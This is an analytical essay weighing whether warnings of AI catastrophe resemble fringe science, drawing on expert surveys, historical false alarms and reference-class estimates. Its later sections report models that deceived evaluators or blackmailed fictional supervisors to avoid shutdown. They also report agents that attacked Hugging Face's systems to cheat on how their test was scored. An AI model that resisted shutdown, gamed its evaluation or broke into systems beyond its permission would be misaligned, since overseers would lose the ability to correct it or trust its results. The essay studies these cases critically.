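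About nine in ten of the people invited to the latest survey did not answer. If none of them would have put the chance at 10 per cent or more, the share of researchers who do would be about 5 per cent instead of 51. That assumption is extreme, and Grace and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. But self-selection can strongly affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer was around 50 per cent.

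Even with these doubts, the surveys are strong evidence that the warning is no longer a fringe claim among AI researchers. Hundreds of them consider catastrophe a serious possibility, though few think it more likely than not. The surveys are poor evidence of how large the danger is, because respondents have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured whether experts who doubted warnings of AI catastrophe knew the case for them. Historians can rarely find this out about old disputes. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their knowledge of several concepts from AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems.

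Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as their own survival. It is central to the argument that a machine could become dangerous without anyone intending it. Among survey respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Fifty-eight per cent knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which refers to methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Yet 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI.

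People who knew more about the research were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they do not know the research.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Some of the gap may also come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship he belonged to. Nearly all the safety researchers rejected the idea that we can always switch AI off, and they may have made up as many as ten of the roughly 25 people who knew about scalable oversight. Without them, the share of that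 group who accepted the idea could rise from 15 per cent to about 25 per cent. People may also study these concepts because they are already worried.

Most participants didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed with the idea behind it, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Field also had participants read a short article, usually one warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. His survey is good evidence that many AI specialists hold opinions on the danger without having studied the case for it, but not that studying it would change their minds.

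### Positions in late 2026

In 2023 AI researchers and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Signatories had to agree that the danger deserves work, but not that it is probable. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, reported that experts disagree about loss of control.

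People predicting AI catastrophe mostly seemed to be losing the argument from late 2024 until the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek that September. That changed after July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, with a public warning. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

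People inside AI companies know the newest systems better than outsiders do, but their employers benefit when their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind made this point about herself in one of twelve interviews described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The group that filmed the interviews acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts. However, the commercial motive does not easily explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development and Altman agreed.

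The public is receptive too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view and that about eight in ten consider it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Specialists remain divided. In November, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the chance low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say.

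The best-known sceptics doubt these warnings for different reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks today's language models lack the understanding of the world that real intelligence needs, and that engineers will be able to build safe goals into better systems. TVW quotes him as saying the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling AI, and with it the information people see. The psychologist Gary Marcus also doubts that language models lead to general intelligence, and worries more about the harm unreliable systems do when companies deploy them widely.

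Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect organisations to take decades to adopt it fully, which would leave time to correct mistakes, and they think people can keep control by limiting what systems are allowed to do. Unlike the sceptics Field found, they have examined the warnings at length. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October poll of 103 AI authors, most of whom also saw the main dangers in how people use AI.

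### Which predictions have come true

Some of the behaviour that the early warnings described has now occurred. TVW mentions models that disobeyed instructions during tests, and others that tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. The blackmail occurred in simulations that researchers had designed to elicit it, so it shows that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

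The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because the target was real. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, according to the investigation that Smartmania summarises. Their main aim was to find out how their test was scored and cheat on it. This resembles Wiener's worry, since people had given the agents a goal and the agents pursued it in a way that nobody wanted. It also weakens Etzioni's 2014 objection. Intelligence and autonomy are different, but companies now deliberately build systems with both. However, the agents were taking a hacking test, which made an attack more likely than it would be in other work.

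Good's intelligence explosion remains unconfirmed. Researchers have built programs that propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that this does not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Nobody can directly test the claim that AI could cause human extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that would have to come first. They can measure, for instance, whether a model still resists shutdown when nothing in the situation encourages it to, whether such resistance becomes more or less common as models improve, and whether a system can keep running on outside computers while people try to remove it. If a model did not resist shutdown and could not keep running in this way, that would be evidence against danger from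 that model, but not from a more capable one built later.

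## Whether AI warnings belong with fringe science

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so people often judge warnings of AI catastrophe by what they resemble. People who group them with doomsday prophecies will expect them to be false, while people who group them with an engineer's report of a cracked dam will want them investigated. Each group is a reference class with its own base rate of true claims. Any new claim belongs to many such classes, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference-class problem.

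In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so forecasters estimating the chance that Greece would leave had no past cases to count. They could instead have used the record of failed negotiations, of states withdrawing from international agreements, or of forced changes of currency. They had to choose among these records by judgement, and the choice could change their estimate.

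### Cults and prophecies of doom

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski argued for grouping AI warnings with apocalyptic religion in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words. He imagines visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose arguments seem irrefutable after an hour. A listener can take the inside view and judge those arguments on their merits, or take the outside view and notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

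Ceglowski thinks the outside view counts heavily against people who fear superintelligent AI, because they expect an all-powerful being that will bring either immortality or destruction, and they say action and money are urgently needed. He also compares the subject to string theory because nobody could test either with the technology of the time.

The failure of every past prophecy of the end of the world is weaker evidence against new warnings than it looks. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that humanity can only go extinct once, and that nobody would be left to record that a prophet had been right. This argument applies equally to every such prophecy, so it doesn't support AI warnings in particular.

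Defenders of the warnings also reply that resembling a cult is evidence against a claim but should count only once. Suppose a reader gives a warning a 10 per cent chance of being right, then learns that it has the marks of a cult, which are five times as common among false warnings as among true ones. The odds that the warning is right fall from 1:9 to 1:45, or a chance of about 2 per cent. If the reader then learns that the group also asks for money, the estimate should hardly change, because cult-like groups usually do. The reader still has to consider other evidence, including the arguments themselves.

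AI warnings belonged to fringe science for decades, but the AI Impacts surveys show that they no longer do. Ceglowski's point about testing is also weaker now that researchers run experiments on whether models deceive people or resist shutdown.

### Fear of new technology

Critics also say that people have always panicked about inventions. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains were driving passengers mad. On this view, AI is another harmless invention, and people who warn about it keep raising false alarms about new models that companies then release without disaster.

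The comparison with trains is poor because those doctors feared local harm, not the end of humanity. When the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started in 2008, some people did fear that it would destroy the Earth. But specialists had studied that danger and agreed there was none, whereas specialists disagree about the danger from AI.

The "millennium bug" is harder to interpret. Programmers expected computers that stored years as two digits to fail on 1 January 2000, but very little went wrong. They had spent years repairing the software, so this doesn't show that the warning was false. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, though, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

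Critics who accuse people of crying wolf about AI need to point to predictions that have failed, and they seldom cite any. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Asking for a pause is also different from predicting disaster without one. But some campaigners have invited the accusation by proposing strict controls at levels of computing power that harmless models had already passed.

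A run of safe releases counts against someone who gives a probability of catastrophe for each release. If every release carried an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, ten in a row would pass safely about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), but 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Someone who says only that disaster will come eventually avoids this test, and critics can fairly complain about that.

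### Expert warnings of hazard

AI warnings might instead belong with warnings about chemicals, epidemics and other hazards. Opponents of strict regulation often say that such warnings are usually false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four of the warnings had been false alarms.

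They took most of the 88 cases from four works by other writers and added the rest from further reading and interviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that it did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence for another third was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest had never led to regulation, involved other risks that the critics had overlooked, or required a choice between two dangers.

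The genuine false alarms concerned a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and swine flu. In 1976 a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and the government set aside $135 million for vaccine to immunise the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of whom died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this.

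The figure of 4.5 per cent (four out of 88) doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because the list began with cases that somebody had already called false alarms and left out most warnings, true or false. The definition also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count, because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner show that critics of regulation exaggerate their examples. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but supporting that would require a full list of warnings, which nobody has.

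*Memetic Judo #1* includes Will Petillo's tally of global dangers that many experts took seriously. He counts Malthus's prediction of overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people averted, at least in part. Petillo listed these four cases from memory, so they don't establish a base rate for such warnings.

### Clarke and Eddy's neglected warners

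In their 2017 book *Warnings*, the American security specialists Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy look for ways to recognise a good warning. They study people they call Cassandras, after the princess who foresaw the fall of Troy but could not persuade anyone. The book presents seven case studies of past disasters (Shelf Awareness, 2017), then turns to present dangers, including AI.

Clarke and Eddy's criteria cover the warner, the decision makers, the predicted event and the critics. A typical Cassandra is a proven technical expert who works from data, feels personally responsible and may have an off-putting personality. People tend to ignore a warning if it sounds outlandish, if nothing like the predicted event has happened before, or if nobody is clearly responsible for acting.

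Clarke and Eddy's chapter on AI presents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a possible Cassandra. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) considers the chapter a fairly good account of his concerns but finds two mistakes. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did. They also wrongly said that Yudkowsky wanted a system of checks and balances, which would no more help humans control the AI he fears than it would help mice control humans.

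The reviewer, who picks companies to invest in, also doubts the criteria. Thousands of people warn that one company or another is in trouble, and the correct warning about Citigroup in 2008 looked much like the mistaken ones. He applied the criteria to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own cases, and found that those warnings would have received somewhat low priority.

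Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria mainly from warnings that came true, so they can't show how often false warnings have the same features. They even count a difficult personality in a warner's favor, whereas Gardner lists it as a trait of cranks. Big Think describes Cassandras as experts with strong data whom other experts dismiss, and a reader could easily turn that description into the Galileo gambit, the argument that a claim is probably right because experts reject it.

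### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell and others who take AI risk seriously often cite a case from nuclear physics. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech. By his own account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction shortly afterwards.

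Rutherford had a good argument about the method he knew. Physicists were firing charged particles at nuclei, and nearly all of them missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which can reach a nucleus easily because they have no charge. If each reaction released two neutrons that caused two more reactions, about 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. But Szilard didn't know of an element that would do this, and nobody discovered uranium fission until December 1938.

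The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford's public remark did not express his whole view. In private, Rutherford had told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence and that someone should keep an eye on it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not expect atomic power to become practical but still thought it deserved attention.

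Like other famous successes, Szilard's success is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right. But it shows how an expert can correctly reject every known method and still be wrong about what is possible. Jeffreys made the same mistake about continental drift.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses several reference classes to estimate the chance that AI more capable than people will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and offers the figures as a starting point.

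One class consists of species that were much more intelligent than those around them. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is

50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%

If he counts by genus, the next larger biological group, 67 per cent of the large animals disappeared. Dividing that by the four genera of great apes gives 16.8 per cent, or about 1 in 6. If he divides the 50 per cent by all 450 primate species, the result is only 0.11 per cent. These figures have no time limit, so he adjusts them to cover the first 50 years, assuming that AI would act faster than humans did.

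A common argument for worrying about AI compares humans to gorillas, which now depend on us because we are cleverer. The comparison's weak point is that gorillas didn't design humans and couldn't test them first.

Another class consists of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in the next 50 years is

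50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

Freitas-Groff's weighted average across such threats is about 1 in 19,000 over 50 years. That figure may be too low for AI because AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue a goal and respond to people's defences.

His overall average depends on how he combines the classes, so someone could get either a frightening or a reassuring number from the same table. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which the largest estimates dominate, is 3.75 per cent, or about 1 in 27. The geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, is 0.03 per cent, or about 1 in 3,100, because very small estimates pull it down.

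### Does any class fit?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class can yield a probability of extinction from AI. In their view, past animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but they have no comparable theory for AI.

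The alternative is expert judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12 per cent or more. The median among people with excellent records of forecasting other events was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such records are no help in judging forecasts of very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second forecaster who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

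They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Freitas-Groff accepts that two sides can keep proposing rival classes. But he replies that some are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For example, a sceptic who gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has to explain why the fate of the large animals matters so little.

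Without a reliable way to calculate the probability, nobody can show that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments using these estimates to justify burdensome restrictions on people who reasonably disagree. They are right, because a figure that can change a hundredfold depending on the type of average is too unreliable to support a law. But their objection doesn't rule out governments paying for research and tests.

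### AI warnings beside the earlier cases

Comparing features separately avoids having to choose a single class. For each feature, the table lists the accepted and rejected claims from earlier sections that most resemble AI warnings.

| Feature | AI warnings | Similar accepted claim | Similar rejected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing of proponents | High, including leading AI researchers | Asteroid impact | N-rays |
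| Mechanism | Plausible steps, but no theory of how likely they are | Continental drift | Weber's pulses |
| Testable intermediate claims | Yes, but not for the final outcome | Asteroid impact | Cold fusion |
| Evidence in better tests | Not yet clear | Scabland floods, where it grew | N-rays, where it vanished |
| Interests | Strong on both sides | Handwashing | Animal magnetism |

The people who warn about AI have a scientific standing that Velikovsky and the circle-squarers lacked, but Blondlot was a respected physicist and was still wrong about N-rays. Specialists are also less reliable about their field's future than about its present, and AI researchers have often promised too much. Japan, for instance, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its "Fifth Generation" computers and ended the project in 1992 without the breakthrough it had promised.

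The mechanism described in AI warnings doesn't conflict with any well-tested result, as cold fusion and perpetual motion do, so the Paris Academy's reason for refusing to examine perpetual motion machines doesn't apply. But nobody can yet calculate how likely each step is. When physicists feared in 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they understood the nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not.

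Evidence from better tests could change this assessment the most. The case for the warnings rested first on thought experiments, then on simulations in which models misbehaved, and then on a real attack on Hugging Face. This growth in evidence looks more like the history of the scablands than that of N-rays, but it is partly due to more people looking and to companies giving models more freedom. If dangerous behaviour became rarer as researchers removed prompts that encourage it, even while models kept improving, the warnings would start to look like Rhine's card-guessing scores, which fell as controls tightened.

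Both those who warn about AI and those who dismiss the warnings have something to gain. AI companies may benefit when their products sound powerful, and safety organisations raise money from people who are worried. But companies and their investors also profit from avoiding regulation. According to Hansen and Tickner, leaked documents show that some regulated industries recruited reputable scientists to call on when their products came under suspicion. These interests are a good reason to check who paid for a study, but since both sides have them, they don't show which side is right.

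### Belief, attention and the separate claims

Comparing AI warnings with fringe science does not justify either being confident that AI will cause a catastrophe or dismissing the possibility. "AI catastrophe" also refers to several different claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended | Tests and at least one real attack | Believe it |
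| AI will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work | Rapid progress, with disagreement about dates | Prepare for it |
| AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate | Unconfirmed | Measure it |
| People will be unable to stop a hostile system | Little, but partly testable | Test each new generation of models |
| The result will be human extinction | Arguments and analogies only | Examine the arguments and keep an open mind |

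Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the last. Critics who call the whole subject science fiction ignore the evidence for the first claim, and campaigners sometimes present that evidence as if it established the last.

Splitting the argument into steps also helps explain why experts' estimates differ so much. Suppose catastrophe requires four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, once the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 41 per cent overall (0.8⁴). Someone who gives each step 20 per cent arrives at 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴), about 250 times lower. Neither has to be unreasonable about any single step. This calculation leaves out other possible routes to catastrophe.

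It is easier to decide whether the warnings deserve attention, because a warning can be worth investigating even if it is probably wrong. In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for an experiment, and by March he and Walter Zinn had detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need.

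Fermi did not have to believe in the chain reaction for that experiment to be worth its cost. Tests of whether people can shut down an AI system are also worth running, even for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well below 1 per cent, because they cost little and might reveal a lot. Ceglowski is right to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives, because they can justify any expense. Such arguments are a poor reason to halt all AI development, which would cost a great deal if the danger were not real. Officials made this kind of mistake in 1976, when they went straight from a reasonable worry to vaccinating 40 million people instead of making the vaccine and waiting.
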